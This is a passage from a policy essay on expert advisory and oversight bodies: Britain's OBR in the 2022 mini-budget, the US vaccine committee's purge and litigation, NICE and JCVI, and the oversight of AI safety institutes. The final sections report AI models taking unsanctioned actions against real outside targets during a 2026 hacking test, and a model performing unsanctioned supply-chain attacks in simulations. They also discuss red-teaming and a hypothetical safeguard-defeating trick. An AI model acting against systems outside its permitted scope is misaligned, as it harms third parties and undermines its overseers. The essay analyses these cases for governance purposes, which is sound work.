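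There is better evidence that access to information matters. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) studied deficit forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 and found that international agencies' forecasts had some of the same problems as the governments' own. The paper suggests that the agencies' staff lacked inside information and picked up political bias when they tried to learn from official forecasts. An outsider who depends on the government for facts may therefore repeat its mistakes in public.

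### The British tax cuts of September 2022

Britain's fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), had good access to information in 2022 but could not choose when to publish. The law required at least two forecasts a year and let the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, set the dates. On 6 September, Kwasi Kwarteng's first day as Chancellor, the OBR sent him a draft forecast. It offered to update the draft for publication alongside his planned tax announcement, but he did not accept.

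Hughes (2023) later disclosed, in *FOI Information on preparatory work for the mini budget*, that the draft was bleak even before any tax cuts. It predicted a year-long recession and annual borrowing that averaged £21.8 billion more than the OBR had forecast in March. The government was on course to meet its main debt target with £27.2 billion to spare, but the latest energy prices and interest rates reduced that margin to £8.8 billion.

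Mel Stride, a governing-party MP who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, told Dunn, a New Statesman journalist, that withholding the forecast could affect the cost of government borrowing. Civil Service World's *Treasury refuses to publish OBR forecast alongside emergency minibudget* reports that the Treasury replied that it would keep to the two forecasts a year the law required.

On 23 September Kwarteng announced £45 billion of tax cuts. Interest rates on British government bonds (gilts) rose by more than a percentage point in four days. Kwarteng formally commissioned a forecast three days after his announcement. He and the prime minister, Liz Truss, soon lost their jobs.

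Pension funds made the turmoil worse. Many had invested through funds that borrowed heavily to buy gilts. A fund with £30 of its own money might borrow £120 and buy £150 of gilts. If gilt prices fall by 20%, the gilts are worth £120, the fund's own money is gone, and it must find more cash or sell, which pushes prices down further. Bank Underground's *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023) estimated that funds of this kind faced about £66 billion in demands for cash before the Bank of England stepped in.

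Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) estimate in *What caused the LDI crisis?* that these forced sales lowered gilt prices by about 7%, roughly half the total fall. They compared gilts of similar maturity that the funds held in large or small amounts, since the tax announcement should have affected both about equally. They did not measure the effect of the government's announcement directly, but attributed the remaining half of the fall to it. They also could not separate the effect of the tax cuts from that of the missing forecast.

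In *Did Liz Truss Crash the Economy* (2025), Europe Economics calls it "implausible" that the announcement played a significant causal role, though it accepts that other economists disagree in good faith. The remaining half of Pinter and colleagues' estimate is the easiest part to dispute. Still, it is hard to believe that the announcement played no part, because yields rose so sharply straight after it. How much the missing forecast contributed is much less certain. Investors could see without the OBR's help that the tax cuts were large, but the refusal to publish may have made them suspect that the numbers were bad.

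The UK Parliament's *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* changed who decides when a forecast appears. The Treasury must request an OBR report before a minister announces "fiscally significant" measures to the House of Commons. If it doesn't, the OBR must alert the Treasury Committee and prepare a report on the cost as soon as reasonably practicable. The threshold is 1% of GDP in any financial year, according to Full Fact's *Have changes to the role of the OBR been set out*, so the 2022 tax cuts would have exceeded it. Temporary measures responding to an emergency are exempt.

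A determined government could still announce a measure before the OBR has assessed it. The OBR usually wants ten weeks' notice for a full forecast, while the 2022 crisis developed in days. But ministers can no longer expect to avoid an independent assessment of a large permanent measure's cost just by not asking for one.

Finance ministries are unusually sensitive to publicity. They borrow from investors who can demand a higher interest rate within minutes, and anyone can compare a budget forecast with the result a year or two later. A drug regulator does not pay more to borrow when it approves a weak drug, and harm from air pollution may take decades to appear. Publication will probably have less effect on technical agencies unless a court or legislature can impose a penalty that markets don't.

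### Objections to publication

Publicity may make advisers cautious, since an agency can use their candid doubts against them, as the EPA did over ozone. *Scientists Quit Government Drugs Body Over David Nutt Sacking*, a press report reposted by the Media Awareness Project, described fears that experts would become reluctant to join advisory panels after Johnson dismissed Nutt. Those fears are mainly a reason to protect advisers from dismissal. An overseer can protect candour by publishing its conclusions and reasons but keeping its drafts private. The OBR normally does this, exchanging several rounds of figures with the Treasury before it publishes the final forecast.

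Publication can also expose secrets. The OBR's September 2022 note was marked as market-sensitive, and the government could reasonably say that it needed to develop policy in private. The Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's freedom of information law, ordered its release in 2023 but called the case finely balanced. By then the note could no longer affect the decision. An overseer can avoid some of that delay by publishing its main conclusion promptly and withholding sensitive details. It could also show the full report to a legislative committee in confidence, so that people with power would still see it.

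Public criticism may harden an agency's position, because officials who have defended a decision in the press will be embarrassed to change it. Johnson publicly dismissed Nutt's comparison of ecstasy with horse riding as a political point, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*. But the government had rejected the council's advice on cannabis before that argument began, so the case is weak evidence that publicity made ministers more stubborn.

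An overseer can reduce the risk by showing the agency its findings privately and setting a publication date. Officials can then fix the problem without reversing themselves publicly. The OBR warned Kwarteng privately in 2022, but he knew it could not publish the forecast unless he asked it to.

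## What happens when advice is made binding?

A body with binding power doesn't have to persuade officials or find an audience that can punish them, because its decisions have legal force. That removes the problem of ignored advice, but it also gives politicians a stronger reason to control the body.

Few bodies are wholly advisory or wholly binding. The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. The CDC's director can decline a recommendation, but once the director adopts it, other laws make it binding on insurers and government health programmes, which must pay for the vaccine.

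### How a vaccine recommendation becomes a legal duty

For private insurance, the process has four steps:

1. A working group reviews the research and drafts a recommendation.
2. The full committee examines the evidence in public and votes.
3. The CDC director decides whether to adopt the recommendation. A federal regulation says that it has no effect on insurance until then.
4. Insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient.

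Federal law also ties Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, and some veterans' benefits to the committee's recommendations (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). The committee has the most direct power over Vaccines for Children, which supplies free vaccines to children whose families might not be able to afford them. The law requires the health secretary to buy the vaccines on a list that the committee draws up and votes on separately.

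States have attached further consequences to the committee's recommendations. Nearly 600 state and territorial laws and regulations refer to them, for example to decide which vaccines children need for school. That count comes from states that sued the government, but government lawyers also relied on it in *Defendants-Appellants’ Motion to Calendar Oral Argument at the Earliest Available Date* (Woodward, Mimnaugh and Zorn, 2026).

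A court filing quoted in *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) called the committee "a primarily advisory body" because its recommendations do not take effect by themselves. That description fits the committee's role in private insurance but understates its power over Vaccines for Children.

### The committee's new members

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He announced the first replacements two days later. Choosing members had previously taken about two years and involved a public call for candidates, letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms.

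The new members soon changed the committee's advice. In June they voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September they stopped recommending routine COVID-19 vaccination and left the choice to patients and their doctors. In December they voted 8 to 3 to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus. The CDC put all three votes into effect. Researchers who study FDA committees measure how often the agency follows its advisers, and by that measure the CDC followed its advisers every time, even though Kennedy had chosen them.

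In May 2025, before the dismissals and without consulting the committee, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of vaccines recommended routinely for children from 17 to 11, again without a committee vote. O'Neill relied on advice from three other federal health officials and on a comparison with countries such as Denmark, Germany and Japan.

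Kennedy's department was willing to bypass even a committee he had appointed, so the legal force of the committee's votes can't be the only reason he replaced its members. But that legal force did make a friendly committee more useful. Although O'Neill could publish a schedule alone, the committee set the list for the Vaccines for Children programme. Its vice-chair, Robert Malone, wrote in December 2025 that members would "need to vote" to bring that programme into line with the new schedule.

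### The March 2026 ruling

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 of the committee's 15 members and all the votes the new committee had taken. The order is temporary and rests on his finding that the plaintiffs would probably win at trial.

The government had argued that the CDC could change the schedule alone, under the health secretary's general power to "assist" and "advise" the states. When the judge asked whether a court could review a recommendation to get a shot that causes measles, the government's lawyers said it could not.

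Judge Murphy concluded that the CDC must at least consider the committee's recommendations before it changes the schedule. No law states this duty directly, and the Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* notes that no specific statute governs how the CDC makes the schedule and that the committee came to lead the process over time. Murphy inferred the duty from the laws on insurance, Medicaid, veterans and Vaccines for Children, which all name the committee. He thought those references would be pointless if the director could act without it.

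The inference is reasonable but does not necessarily follow, because the CDC could in principle publish its own advice to parents while insurers kept following a separate list from the committee. The judge answered that no separate list exists, because the committee makes its recommendations through the schedule and the CDC issues only one schedule. If he is right, Congress implicitly gave the committee a right to be consulted when it attached consequences to the committee's advice.

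In ruling on membership, the judge relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement of fair balance. The plaintiffs said that most of the new members lacked relevant expertise and shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines. The government replied that all of them had advanced degrees and that their clinical and research backgrounds varied widely. The judge accepted that many were experts in some field, but the committee's charter specifies expertise in vaccines or immunisation. He found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines, and two of those six were recent appointees whom he assumed to be qualified. He also treated the hurried selection as evidence that the government had paid little attention to balance.

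The judge did not reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed, and the plaintiffs had not asked him to. He refused to ban the committee from meeting because he thought the government should have the chance to assemble a lawful one.

### The appeal

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members. It left the rulings on the January schedule and on the committee's votes in place for now.

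In *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), the government's lawyers mainly argued that appointing an adviser harms nobody, because the committee has to deliberate, a majority has to vote and the CDC director has to adopt the result before anyone is affected. They accepted that courts can enforce fair balance, but only by reviewing decisions that rely on an unbalanced committee. They also pointed out that the committee's membership could not have caused the January schedule, because the CDC had left the committee out of that decision.

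The plaintiffs answered that replacing the members would predictably change the recommendations and reduce vaccination. The three votes of 2025 support the claim that the recommendations would change. The government's argument is stronger on the remedy of suspending the members, because the judge had already suspended those votes and the further step protects the plaintiffs only from future ones. The judge himself called it a close question whether the plaintiffs faced harm that a later ruling could not repair. If the members were not suspended, however, the plaintiffs might have to sue after every meeting, and some parents would act on the new advice before a court could suspend it.

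Government lawyers also complained that the order put the committee under judicial control. They cited an interview in which the plaintiffs' lawyer said that if Kennedy named more members, "you can rest assured that we will act". The plaintiffs said the solution was to appoint credible, qualified people.

Three appeal judges heard the case in Boston on 6 October 2026, and some of them doubted the order, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law allowed the court to block the appointees, and added, "It's hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address." As of late October, the filings listed in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v. Kennedy et al* included no decision.

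The committee (ACIP) has not met since the March ruling. By the time of the hearing, it had cancelled two meetings and was likely to cancel a third, planned for later that month. It is still formally allowed to meet, but 13 of its 15 members have been suspended. Kennedy could appoint others, and his department is accepting nominations until 31 December 2026, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The government told the district court that if it won the appeal it would appoint "a different ACIP, not the current ACIP". The government has not tested whether the judge would accept a plainly qualified committee in the meantime.

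The gap has practical effects. On 5 August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. The committee has not recommended the vaccine, so it cannot get free coverage by the usual legal route. The plaintiffs told the court that people could still get flu vaccines that autumn. But Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, said other questions were also pending, including whether to give babies an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. Medical societies have published their own recommendations. Jason Goldman, until recently president of one of the societies that sued, called these "a Band-Aid", because the societies lack the resources to replace the committee.

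An agency can keep making decisions without a purely advisory committee, as the FDA did when it stopped holding nearly all of its advisory committee meetings on drugs. But if the law requires a committee's vote before the agency can decide, dismantling the committee also stops the decisions.

### Kennedy v. Braidwood

In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on another American panel whose advice binds insurers, the US Preventive Services Task Force. Its 16 volunteer experts grade services such as cancer screening. Under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, insurers must cover, at no cost to the patient, any service that the Task Force grades A or B. Congress had also said that Task Force members should be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure.

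Braidwood Management, a Christian-owned business in Texas, objected to paying for HIV-prevention drugs, which the Task Force had graded A. It argued that the Task Force's members held too much power to serve without presidential nomination and Senate confirmation.

The argument depends on the Constitution's distinction between principal and inferior federal officers. The President must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let a department head appoint inferior officers, who work under the supervision of someone the Senate has confirmed. If nobody could overrule the Task Force, its members would look like principal officers and their appointments would be invalid.

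The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* that members of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force were inferior officers. It relied mainly on the health secretary's powers to dismiss members at any time and to review and block their recommendations before they take effect. The secretary has time to do this because insurers have at least a year before they must cover a newly recommended service. The Court held that the members' statutory independence did not remove either power. The dissenters argued that Congress had never given the secretary the power to appoint the members.

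Supporters of free preventive care welcomed the result because insurers had to keep paying for it. But the Task Force kept its binding power only because a politician controls it. Less than two weeks after the ruling, Kennedy's department called off the Task Force's July meeting.

Congress has three basic choices when it creates an expert panel inside the executive branch. It can leave the panel advisory, in which case the members need not be officers of the United States. It can make the panel's decisions binding but subject to a cabinet secretary's supervision. Or it can free the panel from that supervision and have the President nominate every member. The last choice puts politicians in charge of appointments, and in recent years the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect such officers from dismissal by the President.

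Kennedy purged the vaccine committee 18 days before *Braidwood*, but the ruling suggests that members of a panel like this would have little hope of challenging their dismissal. The fair-balance rule offers a different kind of protection by limiting whom the secretary may appoint, not whom he may dismiss. If the appeal court sides with the government, challengers will have to wait until an unbalanced committee's advice leads to a decision.

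The Task Force and the vaccine committee also differ in what happens when officials do nothing. A Task Force recommendation takes effect unless the secretary blocks it, so a secretary who dislikes one must reject it openly. The vaccine committee's advice has no effect on private insurance until the CDC director adopts it, so the director can block a recommendation by not signing it.

### England's vaccine duty

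England has made similar advice binding without giving ministers a power to block each recommendation. The Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009 oblige the health secretary to carry out certain recommendations of the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty applies only when:

- the recommendation concerns a national vaccination programme, either a new one or a change to an existing one;
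- it answers a question that the health secretary referred to the JCVI;
- an assessment shows that the vaccination would be cost-effective;
- it does not concern vaccination for travel or for people's jobs.

Anything else the JCVI recommends is ordinary advice. A minister who fears an expensive recommendation could try not to ask the JCVI the question, much as an FDA official can avoid calling a meeting.

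No published study seems to have compared how often ministers followed the JCVI's advice before and after 2009. The rate probably had little room to rise, because ministers usually accepted the advice already. For example, they introduced HPV vaccination for girls in 2008 on the JCVI's recommendation. Ministers have since introduced several large programmes under the duty, including HPV vaccination for boys, but they might have done so without it.

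Ministers have still been slow to act on recommendations under the duty. In March 2014 the JCVI recommended a meningitis B vaccine for babies, provided the government could buy it at a cost-effective price. The government and the manufacturers then argued over the price for a year, and vaccination began in September 2015. The JCVI recommended routine chickenpox vaccination in November 2023, and the programme started in January 2026.

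The duty also does not stop ministers from doing more than the JCVI advises. In September 2021 the JCVI declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15 because it thought the health benefit was too small. Ministers then asked the UK's four chief medical officers to consider wider effects, such as missed schooling. The officers recommended one dose, and the government offered it.

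The duty on ministers is meant to make the government offer vaccines, and it doesn't require parents to accept them. The share of English children who had received their first measles, mumps and rubella vaccine by the age of two fell from about 93% in 2013–14 to about 89% in 2023–24, but this fall is weak evidence of whether the duty works.

### England's duty to fund treatments

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service (NHS). It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. If a new drug costs £12,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY, it costs £24,000 per QALY. For many years NICE generally approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

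Since January 2002 the NHS has had to fund the treatments NICE recommends in its technology appraisals, normally within three months. *What's the evidence that NICE guidance has been implemented?* (Trevor Sheldon and colleagues, 2004) examined prescribing data and more than 6,000 patients' records from around the time the duty began. The use of taxanes, a group of cancer drugs, and of the obesity drug orlistat rose in line with NICE's guidance. The use of hearing aids, hip replacements and implanted defibrillators did not appear to change.

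The study did not isolate the effect of the funding duty, but its findings suggest why compliance was uneven. Guidance worked better when it had strong support among doctors and did not leave hospitals with unfunded costs. A funding duty can stop a health authority from refusing a drug because of its cost, but it does not train surgeons or change doctors' prescribing habits.

The government also softened the duty because it was expensive. Since 2017 the NHS has been able to ask for more time when a treatment would cost more than a set amount, initially £20 million, in any of its first three years.

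Ministers have found other ways around NICE's judgements. When NICE rejected several costly cancer drugs, the government set up a Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for such drugs. The fund spent more than £1 billion between 2010 and 2016, when NICE took over decisions about its drugs. In December 2025, as part of a deal with the United States on drug prices, the government agreed to raise NICE's usual range to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. This changed the standard NICE uses to decide which drugs the NHS must buy, though ministers did not overrule NICE on any particular drug.

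### Is binding power worth the cost?

Binding power works best when the main danger is that officials will ignore good advice to save money or avoid trouble. If the NHS will not pay for a drug NICE has approved, English patients can point to its legal duty to do so, without first having to put public pressure on a minister. The vaccine committee gave American families similar protection for decades.

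The drawback of binding advice is clearest in NICE's case, because money the NHS must spend on one treatment is not available for others. Karl Claxton and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost Effectiveness Threshold*, estimated that the NHS gains an extra QALY for about every £13,000 it spends. At that rate, £10 million of ordinary spending produces about 770 QALYs, compared with about 330 if the money goes to a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY. Other economists dispute the estimate, but if it is even roughly right, some of NICE's binding approvals have done more harm than good to patients as a whole. Voters cannot remove NICE's experts, and ministers can say the law left them no choice.

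Governments limit this loss of accountability by narrowing what the experts may decide. The conditions on the JCVI do this, and they seem sensible for a committee that can commit public money. Governments can also narrow a committee's role to weaken it when they find it troublesome. In June 2026 the American vaccine committee received a new charter that, according to Walensky, reduced its role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways of preventing disease.

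The override rule helps to explain why binding power encourages capture. An agency can give way to its advisers and lose *G*, override them and lose *C*, or replace them and lose *R*. It will tend to choose the option with the smallest loss.

| Invented figures | Give way (*G*) | Override (*C*) | Replace the advisers (*R*) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | 10 | 6 | 8 | Override |
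| Binding body | 10 | Not allowed | 8 | Replace |
| Binding body whose members are hard to replace | 10 | Not allowed | 15 | Give way |

In the first row, the public gets a bad decision, but the advisers remain in place to criticise it and advise on the next one. In the second row, their advice is binding, but the decision is just as bad and the independent advice is lost too. Binding power improves the outcome only in the third row, where removing or replacing the advisers is harder than following their advice.

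The table leaves out motives for removing advisers that are unrelated to binding power. The EPA's administrators purged a science board that had no power to require a reply, and Kennedy might have replaced the vaccine committee whatever its legal powers. By contrast, British ministers have not dismissed the JCVI's members en masse since its advice became binding. This difference may be due more to political custom than to law, because a British government could revoke the 2009 regulations by making new ones.

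American law makes the case in the third row hard to achieve. After *Braidwood*, a panel whose advice is binding is more likely to be constitutional if a cabinet secretary can dismiss its members, but that power keeps *R* low. Courts can raise *R* by enforcing the fair balance requirement, as the judge did in March 2026, but they can't easily replace a committee they suspend with a working one.

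## Does evidence from other agencies apply to AI safety institutes?

The drug panels, science boards and vaccine committees described so far advise officials who approve a product, set a limit or commit public money. An AI safety institute rarely does any of these things. It tests a model and reports the results, and the developer usually decides whether to release it. Figures on how often agencies follow their advisers are therefore weak evidence about these institutes. The evidence on auditors and other standing overseers is more relevant to them, but AI models change much faster than nuclear plants or government call centres.

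### What an institute decides

An overseer could affect at least five kinds of decision:

- Which models to test, and for which dangers.
- On what terms to test them, such as how long the institute has a model and what it promises to keep secret.
- Under what safeguards to run a test that could itself cause harm.
- What to publish.
- When to warn ministers, the public or anyone at particular risk.

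Some of these decisions concern a single model, while others are standing policies, such as the rules for granting a model access to the internet. An overseer that meets a few times a year could review those policies but not every test.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has described in detail a decision about safeguards that went wrong. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI models took unsanctioned action against a real software project and other outside targets. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts such actions in 10 of 122 runs and reports no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but staff did not discover it until 28 July, when they stopped the runs within about an hour.

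AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, because a test that denies a model the tools of a real attacker may understate what the model can do. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran.

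An overseer might have asked when AISI had last reconsidered internet access. But AISI says these settings were common practice among testers, so a panel of experts from the same field might well have approved them. An auditor comparing AISI's tests with each other would have had a better chance of noticing the problem, without having to predict what any model would do, because AISI reports that it already used finer controls on network access in all its other evaluations.

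AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it makes decisions about risk, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most testing. Later that month AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Apparently no outside body required AISI to make these changes, so an overseer would have helped mainly by prompting them before the incident.

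The closest parallel among the earlier cases is the US nuclear safety board, which reviews dangerous work that a government department runs itself. The Energy Department carried out the board's advice on the Pantex weapons plant, but took more than five years to do so. Advice on safeguards for AI tests would be out of date long before then.

AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In August the two were still working out the review's scope. If AISI can exclude awkward questions from it, AISI will have much the same advantage as the FDA, which writes the questions for its own committees.

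### Testing before release in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for testing powerful models before release. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen their cyber defences. The framework covers models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, sets that threshold through a classified process. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

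Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law behind it. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, but OpenAI said that it limited the release at the government's request. Both cases came before officials finished the framework in August, and its terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the government now approves every major release or stepped in only twice.

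Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, on the day companies met there to review it. Fortune (2026) reported that even much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

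The secrecy could affect Britain too. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models even if the developers want to provide it.

An overseer of the American centre might also miss the most important decisions. The order lists the officials the NSA's director must consult about the threshold, none of them from NIST, the centre's parent agency. NIST's director has only a consultative role in designing the framework. An overseer with full access to the centre's files could therefore learn how it tests models without learning why the government restricted one.

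### Five differences from an FDA approval

| Feature | FDA drug approval | AI testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Dated decision | Approval or refusal on a known day | Often none, because the developer chooses when to release |
| Public record | Usually staff papers and a public vote, if a committee meets | Whatever the government or institute publishes |
| Legal standard | Evidence that the drug is safe and works | No public standard for release |
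| Party able to sue | A company the FDA refuses; others with more difficulty | Possibly a restricted developer; others mainly for documents |
| Time for advice | Usually months | In the US, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |

Researchers could calculate how often the FDA agreed with its committees because each vote led to a decision they could look up. They could not do the same for most of an institute's work. The clearance of GPT-5.6 resembles an approval, but it is a single case, known to the public from a press report. As with the FDA, agreement would not prove influence. If an overseer urges AISI to test a model and AISI does so, the developer may already have offered the model for testing.

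Private advice should persuade an institute's staff about as well as it does at other agencies. Public pressure will be weaker, because it requires an overseer with access to the facts. An overseer that relied on AISI's published reports would know only about the tests AISI had chosen to describe.

The EPA lost its 2009 case on soot partly because judges could compare its reasons with the legal standard in the Clean Air Act. Trump's order sets no such standard for releasing a model, and the NSA's threshold determines only which models the framework covers. In June, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approval process "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported. The August framework may contain firmer criteria, but a court or overseer would need to see them to judge whether officials had misapplied them. Without a standard, officials who had to explain their decisions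 would still give reasons, but the evidence from the EPA gives little reason to expect better decisions.

The order gives no one a right they can enforce against the government in court. People can still sue under other laws, as Protect Democracy did under the Freedom of Information Act, but winning that case would produce documents without changing the testing decisions. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a licensing system with no basis in statute. That may be right, but a developer would first have to sue. OpenAI complied with the government's request, and a company that needs official goodwill for its next model has good reason not to sue over this one. The EPA's opponents included environmental groups and states, which did not need the agency's approval for anything they sold.

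The FDA sends its committees briefing papers two to three weeks before a meeting. If an American AI panel received papers two weeks before the end of a 30-day window, testers would have about 16 days to examine the model and write up the results. Congress gives agencies 45 to 180 days to answer its standing overseers, so an agency that answered the panel on any of those schedules would probably do so after the model's release.

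Late advice could still be useful for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. An overseer would usually do better to advise on the testing rules before developers release the next model. That makes the record of auditors more relevant than that of FDA panels, though agencies often take years to carry out an auditor's advice.

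### Do institutes hold back bad news about developers?

AI developers mostly choose whether to let an institute test their models, whereas a drug company has to give the FDA its data before it can sell a new drug. In 2025 AISI described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". The American centre also relies on voluntary access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have provided since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

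This arrangement gives an institute a reason to avoid offending developers. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having a clear lead in advanced models. If one of these three stopped cooperating after a harsh report, an institute would lose early access to about a third of the models it most needs to test.

The best-known unpublished study does not show that this has happened. In autumn 2024 researchers took part in a red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. They wrote a report on the vulnerabilities they found, but it was never published, one participant recalled in *unofficial publication* (2025). According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing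 similar studies had also been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

If those accounts are right, officials feared their political superiors more than the companies. They may have misjudged what the new administration wanted, since it called for the same kind of testing in its AI plan of July 2025. NIST did not suppress all such work. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot evaluation, which included red-teaming, of seven applications from five organisations.

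AISI's record is some evidence against the worry. Its August report named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved in the July incident. In September, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), another unfavourable result, this time about an OpenAI model it had tested before release. It still relied on both companies for access at the time.

These publications can't rule out reluctance, because outsiders don't see the reports an institute withholds. The July incident would also have been hard to keep quiet, since it affected outsiders, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported their own incidents. A better test would compare, for each developer, all the evaluations an institute started with those it published. The American centre's halt in publishing, which Congress began to question in August 2026, could result from political pressure,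 commercial pressure or a shortage of staff.

Compulsory testing would make an institute less dependent on developers, but it would also give politicians more control over them. The James Madison Institute warns that any administration would eventually use such testing as a political tool. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, fears similar misuse of the current system. It would accept a temporary power to restrict models if the law also required disclosure and allowed developers to go to court.

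### The reasons for secrecy

In the Protect Democracy case, the American government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, on 30 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It cited national security, confidential business information, the need for officials to speak freely and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.

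Security is a good reason to protect some of this material. A published account of how the NSA measures hacking ability could help a developer hide a model's strengths, or show an enemy which attacks the government fears most. It is less clear why all seven pages of the framework must stay secret when the companies at the White House meeting could review a draft. Advocacy groups argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

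Commercial confidentiality covers most of the 30 records. Of these, 28 are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners are cleared for early access to a model. The government says it drew those names from confidential customer lists, which companies might stop sharing if they expected them to be published. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials favoured particular firms. An overseer with security clearance could check that without publishing the names, so confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold the records from the public than from an overseer.

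The remaining record is a draft executive order on AI security, which the government says includes discussion with its lawyers. Officials need to be able to ask lawyers privately whether a plan is legal. But this draft is the only record the government identified as covering the legal authority for the framework, and the government could state which law it relies on without releasing the draft.

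## Which powers would overseers of AI safety institutes need?

An overseer of an AI safety institute would need at least a legal right to see the institute's unpublished tests and a right to publish its own conclusions. Requiring the institute to reply would help if it had to do so within days. Power to give the institute orders would be useful less often than one might expect, and it would give politicians a stronger reason to control who serves on the oversight body.

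An invented case illustrates the differences. Twenty days before a model's planned release, on day 0, testers at an institute find a simple trick that defeats the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The developer says a fix will take 30 days and objects to any disclosure, because a warning would send attackers looking for the trick. The institute's director agrees to say nothing in public. The overseer learns of this on day 4 and concludes by day 6 that the institute should publish a short warning that leaves out the trick.

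The table shows this case under four designs. In each, the overseer has power only over the institute, so the developer can still release the model on day 20 unless someone else can stop it. A warning would still be useful, because customers could wait for the fix and the developer might decide to delay the release.

| Design | What the overseer must know | Who could act on its view | How the institute could avoid it | What could go wrong |
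|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential advice | The flaw and the developer's objection | The director | Tell the overseer late, or ignore it | Nobody outside learns of the disagreement |
| Publication right | Also how to warn people without helping attackers | Customers, legislators, other governments | Withhold the test results or classify them | Attackers find the trick, or developers stop offering models |
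| Reasoned reply within seven days | Also which options the institute has considered | The director, then anyone who can read the reply | Reply vaguely, or stop the clock with questions | Staff spend the week drafting a defence |
| Binding order | Everything the institute knows about the likely effects of a warning | The institute, which must obey | Go to court, or get the members replaced | The overseer is wrong and nobody can undo the order |

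### Confidential advice

The overseer writes to the director on day 6. The director may have heard only the developer's side until then and may decide to publish. But if the director disagrees, the model is released on day 20 and the public never learns that anyone objected.

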